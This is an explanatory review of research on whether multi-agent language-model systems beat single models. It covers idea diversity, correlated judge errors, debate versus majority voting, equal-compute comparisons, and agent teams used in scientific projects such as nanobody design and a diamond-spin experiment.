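For open-ended tasks, researchers measure how similar the models' ideas are. According to Kohli, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models give strikingly similar responses to such tasks, even when the models come from different families.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific hypotheses. The researchers gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 from the journal *PLOS Biology*. Each model proposed a new hypothesis ten times for each paper. Another program turned each hypothesis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so they could calculate how similar any two hypotheses were.

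They then calculated the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. Ten copies of one idea score 1, and ten completely unrelated ideas score 10. The calculation divides the similarity table by the number of ideas, takes the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues, and exponentiates it. The score is roughly equivalent to the effective number of votes, applied to ideas instead of judges.

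For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model scored 2.9 for variety on average, and ten from different models scored 3.6. For the biology papers, the scores were 2.6 and 3.1. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored 6.5 and 7.4, so the method can detect variety. Using ten models instead of one increased variety for every paper, but only by about a fifth to a quarter.

Bisht and colleagues suspect that training models on human preferences makes their answers converge, though they claim only that the results are consistent with this. The instructions to the models may also be partly responsible, because they required a hypothesis based on a gap or open question that the paper itself identified, and most papers name only a few. Ten human scientists given the same instructions might also have proposed similar hypotheses, but the experiment had no human comparison.

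### What discussion does to the range of ideas

Agents that start with different ideas can become more alike as they talk. Each agent reads the earlier messages before writing its own, so an early suggestion can influence everything that follows. Chen, Tong and colleagues studied this in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), using more than 10,000 research proposals. In a typical setting, groups of agents discussed each of 20 topics in 50 sessions, and each session produced one proposal. Most agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. They measured the diversity of the proposals with the Vendi score. When five PhD students compared sets of proposals, the score matched their majority judgment of which set was more diverse in 87% of comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the quality of a sample of the proposals.

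| Roles in the group | Vendi score | Overall quality (out of 10) | Workability (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students, no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader and junior collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 | 6.43 |
| Mixed ranks | 6.08 | 8.32 | 6.43 |
| No particular roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 6.42 |

The groups of experts from different fields proposed the narrowest range of ideas. On neuroscience, for instance, they kept returning to combinations of multi-scale modeling, synaptic plasticity and clinical applications. The student groups proposed work on attention, memory replay and alternatives to the usual way of training neural networks. The experts' proposals scored slightly higher overall, but the grader considered the students' more workable.

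Chen and colleagues blame authority for much of the narrowing. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on", and in fewer than 1% they opened with an objection. Their messages also stayed closer to the leader's first message than the students' messages did to their first speaker's. Yet the groups with a leader had the second-widest range in the table. The collaborators also wrote much less than the students, about 340 words per session compared with 1,200, so authority was not the only difference. Seniority alone does not explain the narrowing either, because when everyone took part as equals, agents in the role of senior researchers produced a slightly wider range than juniors.

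Chen and colleagues recommend letting agents write down their ideas before they read anyone else's, a technique from human brainstorming. Discussions that began this way started with a wider range of ideas. But in a separate test with senior-researcher roles, the final proposals scored 2.67 per topic, compared with 3.13 when agents could read everything from the beginning, and they scored lower on all 20 topics. With student roles, the two procedures scored almost the same. The procedures also differed in who took part in later rounds, so the test does not isolate the effect of writing first, but it does not support the idea that writing first is enough to preserve variety.

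Splitting the agents into small, randomly chosen subgroups each round looks more promising. Agents read only their own subgroup's messages, and a leader combines the recent discussion at the end. Agents in subgroups kept criticizing each other's ideas in the second half of the discussion, when the ordinary groups mostly agreed. The range of their ideas also recovered partway through. But with another model, o1-mini, subgroups seemed to reduce the range, though the roles in that comparison were not fully controlled.

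Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the average score per topic slightly, from 3.09 to 3.32. Chen and colleagues treat this as a loss of efficiency, because the score per agent fell by more than half. But groups of every size produced 50 proposals per topic, so there was no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the number of agents. Most of their comparisons are between different kinds of discussion. These show that the way agents interact changes the range of ideas, but they provide less evidence about whether the same agents would have had a wider range without any discussion.

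### Which differences reduce shared mistakes

The members of a group can differ in their weights, prompts, information or tools. The best evidence is on differences in weights. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. By the formula for effective votes, any number of judges would be worth at most 1.9 votes with the first correlation and 2.9 with the second. Different weights are not enough if the models' training differs only in the random seed. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of two judges trained this way had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

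Models from different companies don't reliably make different mistakes, though. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family were only slightly more alike than models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. Anyone assembling a panel should therefore measure which models fail on the same questions. Cutting the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2.

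Mixing models can also widen the range of ideas. Chen and colleagues tested groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the student roles, these groups had a Vendi score of 3.40 per topic, compared with 2.75 for groups that used only DeepSeek-V3, and had a wider range on 19 of 20 topics. An earlier test on five topics had found no gain for students but a 34% gain for experts from different fields. That test used half as many sessions per topic, which tends to lower the Vendi score and may have hidden an improvement.

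In *SynthAVE*, changing the prompt did little to reduce shared mistakes compared with adding a new model family. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' choices more random, but the panel's value stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. However, Kohli gave each new prompt to the whole panel, so these results do not show what would happen if each judge had a different one. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, roles clearly changed the range of proposals, but a wider range does not necessarily mean fewer shared mistakes.

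Differences in information and tools could matter more, but these experiments did not vary them. Kohli's judges all read the same sentences, and Bisht and colleagues' models all read the same papers. If nine agents rely on one paper with a false result, having different weights may not prevent the error, but an agent that has read a failed replication has a reason to disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* recommends tying answers to source texts, known as grounding, instead of relying on consensus. Tools can also catch mistakes that the models share, but nine agents that search the same database or run the same faulty program will share its errors.

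## Whether discussion beats the same effort by one model

A group whose members make different mistakes may still do no better than one model that puts in as much work as the whole group. The gain from collaboration is the group's score minus the score of the best single-model method with the same computation:

gain = S_group(C) − S_single(C),

where C is the amount of computation each side may use. A test on these terms is an equal-compute comparison. The single model may make one long attempt, revise a draft several times, or answer repeatedly and take a majority vote. Such a vote counts as a single-model method if one model casts all the votes.

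Suppose a model chooses the right one of two answers 60% of the time on every question and uses 1,000 tokens per attempt. Three copies answer each question three times, reading one another's answers between rounds, and are right on 70% of the questions. Together they use 9,000 tokens per question, enough for the same model to make nine separate attempts. The majority answer from nine such attempts is right 73% of the time, because they are independent, like the judges in Condorcet's theorem. The gain from collaboration is therefore −3 points, even though the discussion scored ten points higher than a single 1,000-token attempt. If a single attempt of 9,000 tokens scored 76%, the gain would be −6 points.

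Researchers have to decide what "the same computation" means. They may match thinking tokens, calls to the model or hours of training, and each choice leaves something out. A count of the tokens that agents write, for example, excludes the computation they use to read one another's messages.

*AgenticSciML* (2025) reports gains of 10-fold to 11,000-fold from agents that jointly design machine-learning methods for scientific problems and improve them over many rounds. These figures compare the final solution with one initial solution, so they include the effect of repeated attempts and selection as well as any gain from collaboration. They also depend on how bad the initial solution was. For example, a final error of 0.001 is a 10-fold improvement on an initial error of 0.01, but an 11,000-fold improvement on an initial error of 11. To find the gain from collaboration, researchers would have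 to compare the agents' result with the best result from one agent given as many attempts and the same tests.

### Debate and voting

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed the best-known form of multi-agent debate in 2023. Each agent first answers alone, then revises its answer over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, it reads its own last answer and those of the other agents, with an instruction to use them carefully as advice. A majority vote after the last round decides the final answer.

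For example, three agents might have to work out 12 + 7 × 3 + 20 − 8 ÷ 4. Two correctly get 51. The third adds 12 and 7 before it multiplies, and gets 75. After reading the other two answers, it finds its mistake and changes its answer to 51. The debate has corrected one agent but hasn't changed the group's answer, since a majority vote before the discussion would also have returned 51.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much of the benefit comes from voting and how much from discussion by comparing a vote before discussion with a vote after it. They used five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives average accuracy when every agent reads every other agent's answers.

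| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Debate had the advantage of more computation. Five agents that debate for two rounds write fifteen answers, while a vote needs only five. Choi and colleagues also tried letting each agent read only some of the others' answers, and having a central agent combine the answers. With a central agent, debate averaged lower than a single agent for both models. Six of their nine debate averages with Qwen are also lower than the single agent's, although they write that debate consistently beats one agent.

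Much of the gap between voting and debate with Qwen comes from the 100 arithmetic questions. Without them, voting and two rounds of debate both score about 73%, while with Llama, voting still leads by more than two points. A larger Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave similar results on grade-school mathematics, where one agent scored 75.7%, a vote 94.3% and two rounds of debate 94.0%. For these models and questions, discussion added little or nothing to a vote.

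### Why debate might not make agents more accurate

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model in which each debating agent has a weight for every possible answer. The chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. If the right answer has a weight of 6 and the wrong one a weight of 4, the agent is right 60% of the time. In each round, the agent reads everyone's latest answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. With five identical agents, on average three answers are right and two are wrong. The expected weights become 9 and 6, so the agent's expected chance of being right is still 9/15, or 60%.

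More generally, let p be the agents' chance of being right, A the total weight and n the number of answers that each agent reads. The right answer starts with a weight of pA and gains pn on average, so the expected chance of being right after the round is

(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

This makes the chance a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. It can still change within a single debate. If all five answers are right, it rises to 11/15, or 73%, and if only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. Over many debates these changes cancel out, no matter how many rounds there are.

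Voting, by contrast, can turn a small advantage into a large one. Condorcet's theorem covers questions with two possible answers. With more answers, voting can work even if each voter is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. However, the general guarantee that Choi and colleagues prove applies only to large groups. With three possible answers and a lead of ten percentage points for the right one, it requires more than 300 voters.

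In this mathematical model, debate can make the vote slightly worse. A majority of the example's five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the discussion but 67.5% after one round, because all five have read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. The arithmetic results are consistent with this. One Qwen agent got 81% of those questions right and a vote among five got 99% right, but after two rounds of debate the vote got only 76% right. The agents seem to have lost the benefit of voting by adopting one another's answers.

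The proof assumes that the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. This holds for identical copies that all read each other. It fails if a weak agent reads stronger agents' answers, which should improve its own, or if a strong agent is surrounded by weak ones, which should make its answers worse. For mixed groups, Choi and colleagues report a similar result about the group as a whole.

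A more doubtful assumption is that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer carries as much weight as a wrong one. This rules out the possibility that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, which might make debate useful. To estimate how much such a bias towards the truth could add, Choi and colleagues stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right. Average accuracy with Qwen rose to about 83%, compared with 76.9% for a vote. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers. When agents instead kept any answer that matched the previous majority, two rounds of debate reached 76.3%, slightly below a plain vote.

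### Puzzles where agents can check an argument

Good arguments should be most likely to persuade on problems where an agent can check a step once another agent has pointed it out. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles of this kind. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out each character's type from the characters' statements about one another. If one agent shows that two statements cannot both be true, the others can verify it.

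Each debater first assigned all the roles on its own. The debaters then discussed one character at a time, and each could revise its label after the discussion. A majority vote on each character produced the final solution, and a supervisor such as GPT-5 broke ties. The standard team had one strong, one medium and one weak model. Wu and colleagues ran 100 puzzles in each condition and changed one feature at a time, such as by adding a fourth debater, using three copies of one model, letting the debaters see each other's confidence, or going through the characters twice.

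Wu and colleagues found that the models' reasoning ability and the team's diversity mattered most, while the order of discussion and visible confidence made little difference. Agents were less likely to correct a mistake when the majority was against them, but effective teams did overturn a wrong consensus. Sound reasoning was the best predictor of improvement. These results are evidence that agents sometimes respond to reasons, contrary to the martingale model, but they do not establish that collaboration helps. A mixed team can improve because its weaker members learn from the strongest, which might have done as well alone with the team's whole budget. A tie-breaker stronger than the debaters can also add accuracy independently of the debate.

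### What gets lost in messages

Another argument against groups is that messages leave things out. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela base this argument on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a group would write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

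where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anyone who has C could write M and then answer as a reader of M would, so the best possible answer from C is at least as good as the best possible answer from M.

The inequality applies to ideal readers, but real models often miss relevant facts in a long context. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, which is false if the agents have read different papers or run different experiments.

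Tran and Kiela tested the prediction by giving a single agent and several kinds of group the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions required combining several facts, such as a person's birthplace and that town's founder. They used four models, two from Google's Gemini 2.5 series and two with publicly available weights. In the sequential group, a planner divided the question into steps, and each worker passed its result to the next. In the group with roles, a fact extractor, a skeptic and two solvers worked in parallel. In the debate group, agents answered and then criticized each other. In every group, another agent combined the results. The table shows average accuracy across the four models and two sets of questions.

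| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential group | Group with roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 36.5% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

With 100 tokens, neither the single agents nor the groups produced useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the best average, though its lead over debate and the group with roles nearly disappeared at the largest budgets. But on the harder set of questions, debate between copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at five of the six budgets. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for a single agent told to examine several interpretations before answering.

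Although the token limits were equal, a single copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 tokens usually wrote about half as much visible reasoning as the sequential group. Even so, of the 1,175 harder questions, the single copy correctly answered 124 that the group got wrong, while the group correctly answered 72 that the single copy got wrong. The group considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer the single copy had missed and sometimes led it away from the question.

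A further test used newer, stronger Gemini models and set no token limit. Both the single agent and the sequential group improved, but the single agent still usually did slightly better.

### Discussion inside one model

The best single-model method may include a discussion within the model's own reasoning, like the "societies of thought" that Kim, Lai and colleagues found in DeepSeek's R1. In an equal-compute comparison, the tokens used for this discussion count towards the single model's budget. If the baseline model does not argue with itself, researchers may attribute the group's advantage to having several agents when it comes only from arguing.

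The finding about R1 weakens older evidence for debate. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models in Choi and colleagues' experiments had no training like R1's, so a separate critic might supply objections that a reasoning model would raise by itself. Any gain from debate between such models may shrink when the baseline is a model that reasons at length. But the study of R1 does not show that discussion within one model is as good as discussion between separate agents. Voices in one context window share all the text written so far, including any mistakes, while a separate agent can start without those mistakes.

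In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied whether a model reasoned explicitly and whether it delegated tool use to sub-agents. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, delegation helped a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights only when the model reasoned first. Without explicit reasoning, it scored 20.0% whether it used tools directly or delegated their use. With explicit reasoning, it scored 40.0% alone and 55.0% as the orchestrator of a team.

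### A small team and a larger model

Żywot and colleagues tested a team of AI agents made up of an orchestrator and three sub-agents, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The sub-agents did not talk to one another. The table compares the team with the same 8-billion-parameter model working alone and with a single model four times as large. All three systems had tools, and the single models and the team's orchestrator reasoned explicitly.

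| Test | 8B model alone | 8B team | 32B model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (tasks that need tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team beat the larger model on one test, tied on one and lost on three. It did better than the small model alone on all five, which is the more informative comparison because both used the same weights. The team also used fewer tokens, averaging between 9,100 and 11,700 per question depending on which agents reasoned explicitly, compared with 19,500 for the single 8B model.

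This is some of the best evidence that an organized group can beat one model, but the two setups differed in more than the number of agents. The single model had to reread its whole history at every step, while the orchestrator read a compact summary of the work so far. Much of the advantage might disappear if the single model had a similar summary. Tools also made the small model worse at GPQA. Without them it scored 50.0%, so the team led the best single-model method by 8.6 points rather than 13.1.

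Żywot and colleagues also found that the size of the sub-agents hardly mattered if the orchestrator reasoned explicitly. On GAIA, the team scored 23.0% with sub-agents of 1.7 billion weights and 23.6% with sub-agents of 32 billion. The benefit therefore seems to come from planning and a well-kept record, with the sub-agents serving mainly as tools. This result supports delegation but provides little evidence about discussion.

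### Searching for formulas and better programs

A research agent can make many attempts and test each one, so it matters whether those attempts should influence one another. In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. They gave a small Qwen model 100 problems and allowed 50 model calls per problem. Either one agent made 50 attempts in sequence, or several agents split the 50 attempts. In some groups, the agents saw one another's formulas and reasoning.

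They measured the quality of a formula as

Q = −log₁₀(NMSE + 10⁻¹⁰),

where NMSE is the average squared error on new data divided by the variance of that data. A formula that always predicts the average scores about 0, and an increase of 1 means roughly a tenfold reduction in error. For every arrangement, a program selected the formula with the smallest error on the training data.

Splitting the 50 calls among ten independent agents raised Q by a mean of 0.70 compared with one agent, and the ten did better on 86 of the 100 problems. The median gain was only 0.11, because a few problems with very large gains pulled up the mean. Even the ten agents found a formula that beat predicting the average on only 38 problems.

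Communication added no clear benefit. When five agents all read each other's previous answers, Q was 0.10 higher than for five independent agents, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to +0.34. When the agents were arranged in a ring and each read only its predecessor's answers, Q fell by 0.33. The ring groups produced a median of two distinct kinds of formula per problem, compared with 8.5 for the independent agents.

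The choice of baseline changes the conclusion here too. The five agents that read everyone's answers scored about 0.53 higher than one agent working in sequence. But five independent agents scored 0.43 higher than that one agent without any discussion, and ten independent agents did better still. Shi and colleagues matched the number of calls, not tokens, so the communicating agents also had more to read.

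Scores also depend on how the final answer is selected. If the program considered only formulas from the last round, the group in which all agents communicated scored 0.75 lower than the independent agents instead of 0.10 higher, even though the agents had produced the same formulas in both cases. A low score can therefore mean that a group found a good answer but failed to select it.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on improving a program that trains a small language model. An agent edited the program, trained the model for five or ten minutes and kept the change if the model predicted new text better. The study compared a single agent, three sub-agents that tried separate changes, and a team of three expert agents that edited the same program in turn before each training run.

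The single agent improved the program for a while and then stalled. With each training run limited to five minutes, the sub-agents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the experts found three. But the three sub-agents could start three runs per round, plus a fourth if a coordinator combined their changes, so they had up to 200 runs compared with the single agent's 50. The coordinator also used a different model, GLM-4.7, while the single agent used GLM-4.6V. A fair test would give the single agent the same number of runs and access to the same models.

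The sub-agents often adjusted one setting repeatedly, such as the width of part of the network, while the experts changed several parts of the program together. The experts' combined edits were more likely to contain incompatible code. Shen and colleagues conclude that discussion suits complex changes and parallel attempts suit simple ones. The difference in the edits supports this, but the experts did not finish ahead on any task in the experiment.

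### Learning from a group and then working alone

A model could also benefit from collaboration during training and then work alone. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) let three models produce answers together, trained each model on those answers, and repeated the process up to three times. Debate was one of several collaboration methods, which also included sending each question to the most suitable model and merging the models' weights. Across 15 tasks, the individual models improved by 8.0% on average, and the groups they formed improved by 14.9%.

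A group of models may be worth running to produce training answers for a single model, even if the group takes too much computation for everyday use. Suppose the group uses nine units of computation per answer and a single model uses one. If producing the training answers and training the model take 80,000 units, the trained model makes up for that after 10,000 questions, since it saves eight units on each.

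The extra training probably explains part of the improvement, so the gain does not prove that the models learned from good discussions. On a set of mathematics problems with tables, three models averaged 61.9% before training, while a debate among them scored only 42.5%. After training on answers from debates, the individual models averaged 72.5%. They could hardly have improved so much by imitating a group that initially did worse than they did. Feng and colleagues report that their method beat other methods of self-improvement by 7.7% on average. The most direct test would be to train the same models for equally long on the best answers they could produce alone.

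### When collaboration has helped

The broadest comparison suggests that whether a group of agents beats a single agent depends mostly on the structure of the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organizing agents on tasks that required many steps and the use of tools. Single agents and groups had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, a group with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 36%. On game planning, where each step limits what can come next, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Sharing one budget among several agents leaves each with less room to keep track of the whole plan.

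On web browsing, groups whose members exchanged findings directly gained 9.2%. Browsing agents can read different pages, so they may have new information to share. This fits the data processing inequality, which implies that a single agent has the advantage only if it already has all the information. However, coordination overhead hurt performance on tasks that use many tools.

Groups helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent scores above about 45%. This is a rough guide, since their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in performance. Shi and colleagues declined to apply the threshold to their formula problems because the original tests do not support extending it to a new kind of task. Kim, Gu and colleagues' model was more useful for choosing between arrangements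 of agents, and identified the best one in 87% of the cases held back for testing.

Checking intermediate work also limited errors. By Kim, Gu and colleagues' measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their results unchecked amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results first. But a coordinator does not always help. In Choi and colleagues' debates, central agents performed poorly.

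Dividing the reasoning into steps can also help when the input is corrupted. Tran and Kiela replaced some of the words in the context with random ones. The single agent was still ahead with 30% replaced, but the sequential group did clearly better with 70% replaced. Masking words had a similar effect. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, so a long or messy context is not enough by itself to favor a group.

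Discussion has helped least when copies of one model answer short questions from the same information. A vote usually does as well with less computation, and a single reasoning model often matches the group. Most of the groups in these experiments had three to five agents, and many used small models, so the results don't show what much larger groups can do on long research problems.

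## What teams of agents have produced on problems people set

In directed joint research, people choose the problem, and a team of agents divides the work, argues about it and combines the results. Since 2025, such teams have designed antibody fragments, suggested new uses for existing drugs, run a physics experiment and produced a proof on one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Researchers would need to give a single agent the same amount of compute to find out whether it could have done as well, but such comparisons are expensive and rare at this scale. Without one, the best evidence is what the agents passed to each other and what they did differently afterwards.

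### Meetings and tournaments

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that works like a university research group. The researchers asked it for nanobodies that would bind to newer variants of the COVID-19 virus. One agent acted as principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a laboratory, and led meetings with specialists such as an immunologist and a computational biologist. The specialists spoke in turn, a critic looked for mistakes, and the principal investigator summarized the discussion.

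The agents decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of inventing new ones. They wrote a workflow that combined three existing programs to suggest mutations, predict how the altered nanobody would fit against the virus's spike protein, and estimate how tightly it would bind. The workflow produced 92 designs. Human researchers made the proteins and measured their binding, and two bound well.

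The laboratory test is good evidence that those two designs bind to the virus, though they may still fail as treatments. It is weaker evidence that the meetings helped, because a single agent might have made the same choices the meetings did about which nanobodies to start from and which programs to use. Swanson and colleagues also found their agents too agreeable, so there may have been little real argument to improve the designs.

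Google's Co-Scientist, which appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, makes criticism a compulsory step. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language. Some agents propose hypotheses, others review them, and a ranking agent compares them two at a time in a tournament. Every hypothesis has an Elo rating, the system chess players use. If two hypotheses have ratings R_A and R_B, the first should win with probability

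1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. Other agents then refine the best hypotheses and return them to the tournament, using criticisms that came up repeatedly in earlier reviews.

The exchange between these agents mainly helps select ideas. But the ratings come from a language model's comparisons, so a high rating means only that a hypothesis did well in them. Laboratory work provided a separate check. For example, some of the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, inhibited cancer cells in a dish. In a 2025 preprint, Google's researchers also compared the system's ratings with those of single reasoning models. The single models used much less computation, so this comparison doesn't separate the value of the tournament from that of extra computation.

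Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, appeared in the same journal that month. Some of its agents search the literature and propose experiments, people carry the experiments out, and another agent analyzes the data. The researchers asked Robin about dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and a first round of tests on cultured cells identified a promising type of drug. Robin then proposed ripasudil, a drug of that type that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil also worked in the cultured cells, but those tests don't show whether it would help patients.

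Robin's second round of proposals used new laboratory data. A single agent could have read the same data, so the result is better evidence for the value of repeated experiments than of conversation between agents.

### The diamond-spin laboratory

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which agents ran the instruments and decided whether the data were good enough. Researchers built the apparatus, described it to the agents and set limits on voltage and power. The researchers asked for a question in machine learning or information science in which physics was essential, but the agents chose it, so the project only just counts as directed research.

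| Role | Model | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers | GPT-5.6 | Suggest research questions |
| Principal investigator | GPT-6 | Judge proposals, develop the theory, set the tests |
| Computational researcher | GPT-6 Astra | Check the mathematics on a supercomputer |
| Experimentalist | Claude Fable 5 | Write control software and take measurements |
| Manager | Claude Opus 5 | Pass documents between agents and help plan |

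Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals and accepted none from the first 17 batches. Some were already known, some contained logical errors, and others were trivial or impossible to test on the apparatus. The proposers couldn't read each other's work, yet they kept arriving at the same ideas. These ideas accounted for 52 of the first 56 fresh proposals, so the manager told later proposers to avoid them. The next nine fresh proposals explored seven new directions. The accepted question was a rejected proposal that a new group of proposers rewrote after reading the principal investigator's criticism.

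The question concerned nitrogen-vacancy centers, defects in diamond where a nitrogen atom sits next to a gap in the crystal. Microwave pulses change each center's spin, and laser light reveals its state. The centers respond slightly differently to the same pulse, so measuring many centers at once gives an average over their unknown errors. The agents tried to work out how many calibration measurements are needed to predict this average for every sequence of up to L pulses that differ only in phase (their position in the microwave's cycle).

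The accepted proposal showed that 8L² + 6L + 1 measurements would be enough. The principal investigator then proved that the exact minimum is L² + 1. For sequences of up to three pulses, this reduces the number from 91 to 10. Every possible response is a weighted sum of L² + 1 basic ones, so the predicted signal for an unmeasured sequence w is

μ(w) = h₁(w)μ₁ + h₂(w)μ₂ + … + h_d(w)μ_d,

where d = L² + 1, the μ's on the right are the calibration measurements, and the weights h add up to one. With fewer measurements, two collections of centers could agree on every calibration and still respond differently to another sequence. The computational researcher independently reconstructed the result for sequences of up to five and six pulses and found 26 and 37 basic responses, as the formula predicts.

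All of this assumes that each center's error stays the same throughout a sequence. The principal investigator asked the computational researcher to test what happens if it changes. For one six-pulse setup, the prediction error stayed at about the level of unavoidable photon-counting noise, as long as hidden rotations between pulses were no larger than about 1.2 degrees.

The principal investigator rejected the first experimental design because it would not have tested the law. That design used nine three-pulse calibrations, and an ordinary interpolation method could already use them to predict the four responses the agents had set aside as targets. The manager suggested redesigning the experiment instead of stopping. The new design used five three-pulse sequences and five shorter ones, so that the law and the interpolation methods made different predictions. For one combination of the four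 targets, interpolation predicted zero and the law predicted a clearly positive value.

The first full run met all ten accuracy criteria the agents had set in advance. But it failed a control test, in which shifting the phase of every pulse by the same amount should have left the signal unchanged. The experimentalist found that the signal had risen by 7.6% over the morning and then jumped by another 2.9% at 11:48, when someone switched on the room lights. The instrument had alternated between two programs, so measurements that should have matched came at different times, and the signal drifted in between. The principal investigator ruled the run inconclusive.

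The agents changed how they collected the data but kept the accuracy criteria. After two short trials, they ran the experiment for six hours, and it passed every test. The measured combination was 40.0 ± 0.4 thousandths of a weighted photon count per shot. The law predicted 39.7 ± 1.3, and interpolation predicted zero.

At several points in the record, one agent's criticism changed what another did. Without the criticism of the first design, the agents would have collected data that could not distinguish their law from interpolation. The principal investigator had already decided that any run with a failed control would count as inconclusive, which makes its verdict on the first run less remarkable, but it still had to apply that rule to a result that otherwise looked like a success.

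The evidence that this required several agents is weaker. Mansouri and colleagues report no run in which one agent attempted the whole study with the same tools and budget. The agents had different information by design, since the experimentalist kept the raw photon counts and the others read its reports, but a single agent could have had access to both. The checks also came from within the project, and the AI reviewers of the final manuscript saw neither the raw data nor the code.

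Single agents can also do laboratory research. In *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026), one agent selected a diamond defect, calibrated its frequency and measured how long its spin stayed coherent. It then added another measurement to check a weak feature in the data. This was routine work compared with deriving and testing a new law. In biology, GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory through more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds, cutting the cost of producing a test protein from $698 to $422 per gram, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*. Neither project can be compared directly with the diamond-spin team, but both show that an agent does not necessarily need a group to run experiments and learn from the results.

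### One gene per agent

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a study of brain-cell data with the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research. The data came from an experiment in which researchers disabled genes in the brains of living mice and recorded how the activity of other genes changed. The experiment covered 1,947 genes linked to disease and more than 7.7 million cells from 74 mice, according to Orelli (2026, *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data*). OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents AI agents as a way to find promising leads in data of this size.

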